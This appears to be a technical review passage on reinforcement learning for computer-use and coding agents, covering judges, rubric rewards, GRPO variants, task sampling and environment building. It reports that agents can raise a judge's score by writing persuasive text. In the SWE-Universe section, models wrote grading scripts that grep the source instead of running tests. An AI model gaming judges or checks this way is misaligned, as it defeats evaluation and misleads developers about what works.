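Rosset and colleagues tested the system on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of human-labeled trajectories that they released with it. The trajectories all come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a browser. In-house experts labeled 140, and outside annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled another 106, with two people labeling each.

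Raw agreement can mislead when most attempts have the same result. If an agent fails 80 percent of its tasks, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with people 80 percent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people each answer "success". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that always answers "failure". On the 140 trajectories, the Universal Verifier agreed with the outcome labels 81 percent of the time, and the agreement expected by chance was about 47 percent, so kappa was 0.34/0.53, or 0.64.

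The table gives the results for outcome labels. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of successes that it rejected.

| Judge (underlying model) | Kappa, 140 set | False positives | False negatives | Kappa, 106 set | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
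| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-5.2) | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 sharply reduced their false positives but raised their false negatives on both sets. On the 140 trajectories, WebJudge's kappa fell. Rosset and colleagues argue from this that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. The comparison supports them, since all three systems then ran on the same model. Still, the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of real successes, and in training those attempts would receive no reward.

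The main kappa scores are probably too favorable. The researchers developed the system on the same 140 trajectories, checking each new version against their labels, so the kappa of 0.64 there partly measures fit to those labels. On the other set, annotators first judged each attempt on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their labels. The kappa of 0.58 uses the labels from this second step. Against the independent labels, kappa was 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62 percent of the attempts that people had considered successful.

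Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Some of these were real corrections. For example, one annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the results. Other changes may reflect deference to a detailed explanation, and the study cannot separate the two. Rosset and colleagues also write that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is true only for the revised labels. On the independent labels, two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other, while the verifier's kappa with the human labels was only 0.39. The evidence for a low false positive rate is stronger, since the rate was 0.05 even on the independent labels.

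Human labels also vary between teams. WebVoyager's judge had a kappa of 0.70 when its own developers tested it, far above any of its results in the table. Rosset and colleagues also had an expert recheck 30 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the benchmark's annotators had labeled successful, and the expert counted 8 of them as failures under Microsoft's guidelines. A strict judge's measured precision would depend on which team's labels were used.

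The choice of judge can change how capable an agent appears. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave an agent running on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6 percent, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0 percent. For Fara-7B, the rates were 74.6 and 37.9 percent.

Rosset and colleagues also asked whether an AI could design such a judge. They deleted all the prompts and had a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite them from the general principles. In about a day, the agent reached roughly 70 percent of the human expert's result. It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual failures, while the expert had found broader rules, such as separating minor issues from critical errors. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them, but this improvement was measured on the same 140 labels it was optimizing against.

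### Judges that inspect the software

Screenshots cannot show a saved file that the agent never reopened. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a way to inspect the live application. A model called the *Judge* writes three to five checks for the task and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The agent fails if any check is violated and succeeds only if all are satisfied. If the recording leaves any checks unresolved, the Judge sends them to the *Probe*, a second model that clicks through the application after the agent has stopped. The Probe is told to look without changing anything, and it returns what it found. It can take at most two rounds of 15 steps each.

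How well this works depends on the Judge's instructions. One task required the agent to disable LibreOffice's Presenter Console, a setting that did not appear in the recording. When the Judge's instructions included the menu path, Tools and then Options, the Probe found the setting in two steps. Another judge's instructions named the setting but not its location, and the Probe stopped after nine steps without finding it.

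Wang and colleagues trained the Judge first on about 1,270 examples from a larger model, then by reinforcement learning against OSWorld's program graders. A correct verdict received a reward of 1.0 without probing and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict received −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with it, and an unresolved one received −1.0. The rewards therefore favored probing only when the recording was likely to mislead the Judge.

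On 414 OSWorld trajectories, the trained Judge agreed with the program graders 74.09 percent of the time without probing and 82.00 percent with up to two rounds of probing. Most of the gain came from the first round. Training mattered less on OSWorld than it appears from the headline comparison, since GPT-5.4 reached 81.88 percent with the same Probe and no special training. The trained Judge, which has only 4 billion parameters, was clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 on phone tasks and slightly ahead on web tasks, and it needed about half as much probing. On the web tasks, it still agreed with the graders only 62.75 percent of the time.

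These figures are not comparable with the Universal Verifier's, because they measure agreement with a program grader rather than a person. A judge that correctly disagrees with the program grader is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues also kept only trajectories that produced the same result in six repetitions, which removes some of the hardest situations to judge.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a second system, also named VeriCUA, which combines clicking with code that reads files and databases. It cannot accept that a requirement was met on the agent's word alone, and it can abstain when the evidence is insufficient. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9 percent of failed attempts, compared with 27.9 percent for a judge that only reviewed the recording. Part of that improvement comes from the scoring, which counts an abstention as a rejection. The system decided 78 percent of cases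 and was right in 88.7 percent of those. In training, a developer could leave out the undecided attempts.

Tools can make a model a better or a worse judge. For AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues recorded people carrying out pairs of similar instructions on a desktop, then swapped the instructions to create convincing failures. In one recording, the instruction asks for a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colors and exports it correctly. The best judge was GPT-5.5, run as a coding agent that could search the recording. It rejected 90.0 percent of the mismatched recordings and accepted 71.8 percent of the valid ones, an average of 80.9 percent. Without tools, its average was 68.6 percent. The average for a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, fell from 77.6 percent without tools to 70.4 percent with them. The people in these recordings wrote no explanations that could mislead a judge, so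 the errors come from missing or misreading the evidence.

### Rubric scores as rewards for open-ended work

When the product is a report or an analysis, there may be no hidden state to inspect, so the judge reads the product and scores it against a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the reward as Σ *wₖsₖ*, where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k* and *sₖ* is the score on it. Many systems divide by the total weight so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

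In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), an agent makes eight attempts at each question, and GPT-5.4 Mini judges every criterion separately. The main criteria are weighted 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by importance. With one criterion of each weight, an answer that meets the two most important would score 1.6/1.9, or 0.84, compared with 0.67 under equal weights. Other criteria describe errors. An answer loses points for making these errors but gains none for avoiding them, so an agent cannot raise its score by writing little and making no mistakes. The total cannot fall below zero.

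*Agent-R²* (2026) applies the method to office work, where the agent inspects source files and produces new ones. Training used 3,000 examples for imitation and 1,000 tasks for reinforcement learning. The judge compares the agent's files with a rubric and reference files, which the researchers generated automatically. A judge that examines the files with tools was too slow for training, so they used one that scores the result directly. Training may therefore rely on a weaker judge than evaluation does, because it needs so many judgments.

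Other projects combine a rubric with narrower checks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for sources and write research reports. The rubric has the largest weight, and smaller rewards cover the format, the quality of citations and the use of search tools.

The way a program handles failed scoring calls can distort the reward. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains a model for open-ended writing, the judge scores each item and the program divides the points by the maximum. If the scoring call fails, the text receives 0.4. This would raise the reward for a poor text that deserved 0.2 and lower it for a good one. The painting project in OpenEnv avoided this problem by leaving unscored attempts out of training.

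*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with such training, using 402 prompts with complicated instructions and about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, written by experts. On the 81 prompts held back for validation, a model with 4 billion parameters improved its average score from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. The responses also became a third shorter, so the higher scores did not come from longer answers. The gain is modest, and it is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. People also might not see the same improvement that the rubric scores show.

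### Whether a judged reward is verifiable

Researchers disagree on whether this still counts as reinforcement learning with *verifiable* rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 work whose title places rubrics "beyond verifiable domains" and a 2026 work that calls them "contextual verifiers".

The argument against calling a judge's rewards verifiable is that its verdicts depend on more than the work being judged. *Autorubric* reserves the term RLVR for rewards from programmatic checks and describes rubric rewards as interpretable but "not deterministically verifiable". In the OSReward tests, 6 to 9 percent of verdicts reversed when the same judge was run again on the same input with the usual randomness in its output. Identical attempts can therefore receive different rewards in training. A judge also reintroduces the reward-model error that program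 graders avoid.

The case for using a model as the judge is that a program can make the same mistake every time it runs. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 decisions by automatically generated program graders and agreed with 82.5 percent of them, no better than for many of the judges above. The program graders in AgentRewardBench missed 44 percent of real successes. On this view, a reward is verifiable if somebody can check the verdict against evidence, and a judge that cites a screenshot for each criterion meets that standard better than a script with an unexplained rule.

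The second argument is right about accuracy, but it uses the word too broadly if it covers every rubric. The criterion "states the 2025 revenue given on page 12" is almost a program check, and two careful readers would rarely disagree about it. They would likely disagree more often about "offers a useful analysis." Even with a shared rubric, the Browserbase annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.36 to 0.45 when they judged how well an agent had worked. It makes more sense to ask the question about each criterion than about the whole method.

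An agent can also influence a judge through what it writes, whereas a script that looks for Amazon's cookies returns the same result whatever the agent writes about them. Most judges receive text that the agent wrote, and in open-ended work that text is the product, so an agent in training can raise its score by learning what persuades the judge.

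## Turning scores into learning

How much a model should change after an attempt depends on both the score and how often the model already passes that task. The rarer a pass is, the more information it provides, and a pass on a task the model always passes provides nothing new. Most current training methods therefore compare each attempt with others at the same task.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

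An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the model's score with an expected score predicted by a second network, the *critic*. The critic is usually about as large as the model and is hard to train when the score comes only at the end of an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model attempts each task several times, and the group's average score serves as the expected score.

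Let *G* be the number of rollouts in the group and *rᵢ* the reward of rollout *i*. The *advantage* of that rollout is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's tokens in proportion to its advantage. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has more influence, even if it happened by luck.

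An agent's trajectory also contains text the model did not write, such as error messages and web pages. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes this text from the calculation, so training changes only how the agent thinks and acts.

### Limiting each update

Rollouts are expensive, so developers often split a batch of them into several parts and update the model after each part. From the second update on, the model differs from the one that produced the rollouts. GRPO's objective takes this difference into account and limits how far one batch can move the model. Training maximizes

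*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*yᵢ*|) Σₜ min( *wᵢₜAᵢ* , clip(*wᵢₜ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *Aᵢ* )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *J* | The quantity that training tries to increase |
| *yᵢ*, \|*yᵢ*\| | The tokens the model wrote in rollout *i*, and how many there are |
| *t* | A token's position in the rollout |
| *wᵢₜ* | The token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it |
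| *ε* | The clipping range, often about 0.2 |
| clip(*w*, *a*, *b*) | *w*, but never less than *a* or more than *b* |

Say a token from one of the two successes had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. At first *w* is 1 and the token's term is 1.73. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases *w* to 1.2 and the term to 2.08. Clipping then holds the term at 2.08, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it. For a token from a failure that also started at 0.10, the term stops increasing once the probability has fallen to 0.08. If an update has instead made the failed token more probable, the unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum in the formula selects it and training can still correct the mistake.

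*DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight, *β*. *DeepSeekMath* set *β* to 0.04, while Pu and colleagues used 0.0001 on one benchmark and 0.01 on another.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO applies its correction at the wrong level. The reward belongs to the whole response, but *wᵢₜ* corrects each token separately on the basis of one sample, which adds noise that accumulates over long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the whole response:

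*sᵢ* = ( probability of *yᵢ* under the current model / probability of *yᵢ* under the old model )^(1/|*yᵢ*|)

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ min( *sᵢAᵢ* , clip(*sᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *Aᵢ* )

The exponent makes *sᵢ* the geometric mean of the token ratios, so long and short responses can share a clipping range. Zheng and colleagues allowed *sᵢ* to fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. But over 1,000 tokens, an average rise of 0.0004 per token makes the whole response about 1.5 times as probable.

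The difference was largest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network, called experts, for each token. After a single update to one such model, about 10 percent of the experts active for the same response changed, which made the token ratios swing widely. GRPO needed a workaround to train this model properly, unlike GSPO. GSPO also learned faster for the same amount of computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

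The reason GSPO works is less certain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a version that kept GSPO's clipping but dropped the weighting by *sᵢ*, and its learning curve mostly overlapped with the original's. This preliminary result suggests that the benefit comes from ignoring responses that have drifted too far. Ignoring a whole response can be wasteful in long agent tasks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that clipping discards every token in a trajectory whose ratio is outside the range, including usable ones, and that an acceptable average can hide large shifts in the middle. *GLM-5* (2026) describes agent training that clips individual tokens. Pu and colleagues avoid the problem by making only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1.

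### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so *rᵢ* minus the mean is always zero. The standard deviation is zero too, and implementations set the advantages to zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, can then change the model, even though the eight attempts took time and computing power.

A group is useful only if it is *mixed*, with at least one success and one failure. Let *p* be the pass rate. If the attempts are independent, all *G* succeed with probability *p^G* and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*^G*, so

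P(mixed) = 1 − *p^G* − (1 − *p*)*^G*

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 48% | 73% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Pu and colleagues argue that earlier projects found the hardest tasks useless or harmful, and dropped them, because they used small groups of attempts at each task. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday applications. The model had only 90 training tasks and attempted each one 32 times before every update. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about 10 updates. Later, groups in which every attempt succeeded became common, and the hardest tasks remained useful the longest. Removing those tasks lowered the final test score by 6.0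 percentage points.

Using 8 rollouts instead of 32 lowered it by 16.4 points. That comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, because the smaller groups also gave the model a quarter as many attempts. For the same total number of attempts, large groups do not produce more mixed groups, meaning groups with both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 2 percent, 64 attempts at one task have a 73 percent chance of producing a mixed group, while 8 attempts at each of 8 tasks produce about 1.2 mixed groups on average. Large groups make the most sense when there are few tasks, as in AppWorld.

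Errors in grading can also produce mixed groups that should not exist. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) applies the same formula to eight correct rollouts and a grader that flips 2 percent of its verdicts at random. About 15 percent of these groups look mixed. With one flipped verdict, a correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, and the only cause is the grader's mistake. (The figure is slightly smaller than 2.65 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation.)

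### Choosing tasks and adjusting their difficulty

One response, called *dynamic sampling*, is to discard groups that are not mixed and draw new tasks until the batch is full. This guarantees useful groups, but generating the discarded ones still takes compute. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mathematics experiments, dynamic sampling raised average accuracy from 45.2 to 46.2 percent and used about 1.6 times as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO.

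Developers can instead predict which tasks will give mixed groups. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes a sampler that tracks recent results and favors tasks with pass rates of roughly 30 to 70 percent. Companies that buy tasks specify pass rates for a similar reason. The formula alone does not justify such a narrow band, because even a task with a 10 percent pass rate gives a mixed group of eight rollouts 57 percent of the time.

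A recent pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because an agent that has failed a task 8 times may be close to solving it, while one that has failed 16 times is probably further away. Duncun and colleagues therefore estimate the pass rate from the whole history, adding half a success and half a failure to the counts. This gives 5.6 percent after 8 failures and 2.9 percent after 16. Their sampler favors tasks whose estimates are close to those of recent mixed groups, and it divides each task's weight by the number of searches and page visits the task usually needs. On questions that required searching a copy of Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 26.9 percent with ordinary GRPO to 30.6 percent, with 15 percent more tool calls. A sampler that always aimed at a pass rate of one half reached 29.0 percent, so the more careful estimate added only 1.6 points.

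All of these methods choose from a fixed set of tasks. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead generate new tasks at whatever difficulty the model needs. They wrote 400 small environments, each a program that produces problems and checks answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and the list gets longer as the difficulty rises.

Training starts at difficulty level 0 in every environment. Each problem comes from a random level between a lower and an upper limit, and the program records the model's accuracy at the upper limit. If accuracy is at least 90 percent after enough attempts, the upper limit rises by one and the count starts again. Once the range reaches a set width, the lower limit rises too, so the model stops practicing problems it has mastered.

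Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. When the range covered only levels 0 and 1, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With a range of 0 to 100, most problems were too hard. Choosing a good fixed range for each environment by hand would be difficult, because the upper limits ranged from 0 to 12 across 256 environments after 400 updates. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave consistently worse results.

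In the largest test, Zeng and colleagues started from a small model that had stopped improving on its original training problems. Training it on the 400 environments for about 1,100 hours of H100 chip time raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points. The two runs used different problems as well as different ways of setting difficulty, so we can't tell how much the adaptive rule contributed. The method also needs tasks whose difficulty can be adjusted. Making a list longer reliably makes it harder to sort, but making an expense report longer may only add to the time it takes.

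### One score for many actions

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. This is crude for a mathematics answer, and more so for an agent, whose trajectories are longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agent trajectories typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one fatal mistake on turn 3, training also discourages the dozens of sensible actions that follow. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the *credit assignment* problem.

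The method works because errors partly cancel across the group. Suppose the earlier group of eight rollouts were attempts to move the budget meeting. All eight opened the calendar, so the advantages for that action add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about zero. Both successes and two of the failures looked up the attendees, so the advantages for that action add up to about +2.3. Three failures deleted the supplier call, for which the total is about −1.7. Training therefore favors looking up the attendees and discourages deleting the call, although no grader scored either action. In longer tasks, the rollouts soon reach different screens and few actions recur in the same situation, so this cancellation is much weaker and training needs more attempts.

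GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. Pu and colleagues instead give all action tokens in a batch equal weight, because long rollouts often contain the recoveries from error that an agent needs to learn. When they restored GRPO's division, performance fell by 5.4 points. Amazon AGI Lab, however, recommends dividing by length so that long failures don't dominate the update. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more probably depends on whether an agent's long rollouts tend to be recoveries or aimless wandering.

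Partial scores let an agent learn from a group in which every rollout fails, but each score covers the whole rollout without identifying the action that earned it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scores' scale. If two rollouts score 0.5 and six score 0, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if the two had fully succeeded. Pu and colleagues found that partial scores lowered their result by 1.8 points. They ran each variant once, so the difference may be noise, and using groups of 32 had already solved the problem that partial scores address. Partial scores could still help with small groups.

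*Process rewards* score individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardized scores for the steps that end at or after it. Each step therefore receives credit for good steps that follow it but not for earlier ones. *TRCA* (2026) uses a rubric to score each change of state during an agent's rollout. When all rollouts fail or all succeed, these scores become the main source of learning.

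Some developers have gone back to using a critic. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one coding session may produce several training samples, which are hard to compare as a group. This happens, for instance, when the agent compresses its history or hands work to another agent. A critic can instead estimate the value of each step, and during training it can use test results that the agent never sees. The developers can then penalize a faulty tool call without penalizing the rest of the session.

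Rubric scores and critics both estimate what an action contributed. Zhang describes measuring this more directly by restoring the exact state before the action, continuing from both the original action and an alternative, and comparing the final scores over many repetitions. The software itself must be restored, not just the conversation, because it may have changed in ways the text does not record. Snapshots make such tests possible in computer environments, but repeating them for every action in a long task would take far more computation than the original rollout.

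### Checking each action with a solver

For some tasks, a program can work out the right next move. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such programs to score every action in three puzzle games. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search finds the shortest solutions from the current position. In Sudoku, a solver picks correct entries for the most constrained cells. In Minesweeper, a solver calculates the probability of a mine under each cell using only the visible numbers.

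An action that matches one of the solver's best moves receives +1. Any other legal move normally receives 0, and an illegal or unreadable one receives −1. In Sudoku, a wrong entry also receives −1. At each position, the model proposes four actions, and training compares their scores. The program then carries out one of the highest-scoring actions, and the process repeats from the new position. Because the compared actions all start from the same position, an early mistake no longer lowers the score of later good moves.

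Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each game separately. VinePPO, one of the alternatives they tested, estimates the value of a position by letting the model play on from it several times. The table gives the percentage of games each version solved without help from the solver.

| Game | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | Verifiable process rewards | Solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
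| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 29.0 | 0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

The advantage is large, but the experiment did not give each method the same total computation. The method also depends on accurate scores. When Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped 20 percent of the +1 and 0 labels in Sokoban, the success rate fell from 28.4 to 14.6 percent.

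They then tested whether training on the games helped with other tasks, starting from a base model with no earlier reinforcement learning. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop is the simulated online store.

| Training | Average of seven reasoning benchmarks | ALFWorld success | WebShop partial score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
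| Mathematics | 49.3 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and games, GRPO | 51.3 | 11.0 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics and games, process rewards | 52.8 | 16.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement in reasoning came from mathematics, and process rewards added only 1.4 points over GRPO on the same games. Partial scores need careful interpretation. On WebShop, the partial score rose fivefold, but the agent still completed almost no purchases correctly.

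Ordinary computer tasks rarely come with a solver. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Yuan and colleagues instead used a stronger language model and rewarded actions that matched that model's. On airline tasks outside the training set, success rose from 26.1 to 46.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for GRPO. On retail tasks, it rose from 41.5 to 55.3 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for GRPO. In telecom, which was absent from training, success rose only from 20.2 to 22.5 percent, and the share of tasks solved in all three trials fell from 7.0 to 4.4 percent. GRPO did worse on both telecom measures, at 13.5 percent and zero.

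Rewards of this kind could penalize a good action that the stronger model did not suggest. Yuan and colleagues also did not compare their method with simply imitating the solver or the stronger model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and how much from access to expert answers.

### Training on thousands of desktops

These methods all need many rollouts, and each rollout on a desktop is slow. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training an agent on Ubuntu desktops like those in OSWorld. The original OSWorld machines used a lot of processing power, froze when many ran at once, and sometimes lost their network connections. Lai and colleagues put lighter virtual machines in containers and spread them over many computers, so they could run several thousand desktops in parallel. Each training batch had 32 tasks, with 16 attempts per task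 and up to 30 turns per attempt.

Attempts finish at different times, so expensive chips sit idle if training waits for the slowest. Lai and colleagues therefore had some machines keep running attempts while others updated the model. The coding experiment in *Li²SAO* (2026), where one attempt can take 300 turns and an hour, can also load new weights in the middle of an attempt.

In such *asynchronous* training, the model learns from rollouts generated by slightly older versions of itself. Lai and colleagues kept their store of waiting rollouts small to limit the gap between versions. Even a small gap may hurt performance. When Pu and colleagues made two updates from each batch instead of one, the second update used slightly outdated rollouts, and their score fell by 17.4 points, the largest loss of any change they tested. Amazon AGI Lab also warns that the software that generates rollouts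 and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities, and that these differences add up over long trajectories.

As in the painting project, Pu and colleagues leave out attempts that a server fault cut short. But if the agent causes the crash itself, for example by using up all the memory, it gets a zero.

Long training runs also make the model's choices less varied, because it repeats what has worked. Researchers measure this as falling *entropy*. Eventually all attempts at a task look alike, mixed groups become rare, and progress stops. Lai and colleagues reached this point after 180 updates. Allowing larger changes per update slowed the loss of variety but also slowed learning.

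Lai and colleagues' remedy, Entropulse, reuses successful rollouts from the whole first phase. These rollouts came from many versions of the model and solve the same tasks in different ways. The researchers selected successes at random for each task, trained the model to imitate them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The table shows a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on OSWorld after each stage.

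| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% |
| Imitating successful attempts by stronger models | 31.9% |
| First phase of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Imitating its own earlier successes (Entropulse) | 41.5% |
| Second phase of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

Entropulse restored variety in the agent's choices but did not directly raise its score. Rewards in the second phase of training were higher with it than without it. Pu and colleagues used the KL penalty to maintain variety. Without the penalty, the variety in their agent's choices collapsed after about 70 updates and its score on the development tasks stalled at 81.6 percent. With the penalty, the score reached 87.3 percent.

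The best ComputerRL agent, with 9 billion parameters, reached 48.9 percent on OSWorld, a record at the time. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this result, because the agents could also call ready-made functions for programs such as LibreOffice. Giving these functions to GPT-4o, with no further training, raised its success rate from 11.2 to 26.2 percent.

### Imitating only the successes

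In ComputerRL, the largest single gain came from imitation, which added 16.7 points, compared with 13.9 for everything afterward. For this stage, Lai and colleagues had several commercial models attempt about 8,000 tasks, used the grader only to filter out failed attempts, and trained their own model on the rest. For tasks that no single model could solve, they let a randomly chosen model from a pool pick each action, which solved some of them.

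Training only on attempts that passed requires fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning, because the developer can collect the trajectories once and train on them several times instead of collecting new ones after every update. But the model learns nothing from failed attempts, and it copies any unnecessary or mistaken steps in the attempts that passed. The examples also limit what it can learn. In ComputerRL, the first phase of reinforcement learning on new attempts added another 10.1 points.

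## Building coding and terminal tasks

Reinforcement learning and filtered imitation both need thousands of tasks. Each OSWorld task took about three hours to set up and check, so 100,000 tasks would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. Coding tasks can be built more quickly because software projects keep public records of problems that people have already solved. As in SWE-bench, a merged pull request and its issue provide the instruction, starting code, reference solution and tests for a task, but not an environment in which the old code still runs.

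In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues built the first public collection of such tasks for training agents. They extracted 64,689 candidates from 358 Python projects, but old versions of a project depend on old versions of other packages, and Python has no universal way to install them. So they kept only 11 projects and spent about 200 hours configuring them by hand to get 2,438 working tasks. Nearly a third came from pandas, a data analysis library. Even so, training a model to imitate just 491 successful attempts by stronger models nearly tripled its score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks.

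### An agent that builds the environment

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, replaced the manual work with an agent. For each pull request, a language model first splits the changes into a *test patch*, which contains the new or edited tests, and a *fix patch*, which contains the repair. The pipeline drops pull requests that have no tests.

The building agent starts from the old code with the test patch applied. It installs whatever the project needs and writes a grading script, which averages 28 lines. The script exits with status 0 if the code passes and a nonzero status if it fails. Command-line programs in every language can report results this way, so the same pipeline works for Python, Go and Rust. The script usually runs the developer's own tests. If there is no simple way to run them, the agent writes a new test.

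The agent can apply or remove the fix patch with a single command, so it can try its script on both versions of the code. When it submits the script, the pipeline checks that the script fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. If the script doesn't meet both conditions, the agent sees the result and tries again until it reaches the turn limit. On a held-out set of pull requests, these repeated checks raised the share of successful builds from 82.6 to 94 percent.

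A script can satisfy that rule without running the program. For a bug in a Scala project, one script used the text-search command `grep` to look for the lines the fix had added. It would have accepted broken code that contained those lines and rejected a correct fix with different wording. The *SWE-Universe* pipeline therefore uses a language model to inspect each script and reject any that only searches the source text. This check runs while the agent is still working, so the agent can write a better script. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* also warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests.

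Strong models take this shortcut fairly often. On 320 test pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished the two versions 85.0 percent of the time, but only 77.8 percent once Chen and colleagues excluded the text searches. They trained a smaller model on successful builds, and it scored 82.5 percent overall and 78.4 percent without text searches. Its 0.6-point lead on the second measure is two pull requests, so its main benefit is that it costs less to run. It did worst on C and C++, at 57.5 percent.

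The full run began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. Removing very large changes and those without tests, and prioritizing pull requests linked to an issue, left about 1 million candidates. The agent succeeded on 75.9 percent of them, compared with 94 percent on the held-out set, which was therefore probably easier. This produced 717,122 environments. Another 90,571 came from pull requests without a linked issue, whose titles and descriptions served as the instructions. The total was 807,693 environments from 52,960 projects, a quarter of them in Python.

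Setting up unfamiliar software is still difficult for general-purpose agents. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) describes a test on 54 projects and research artifacts. Codex and Claude Code built working environments for 23.5 of them on average, compared with 43.5 for a system designed for the task.

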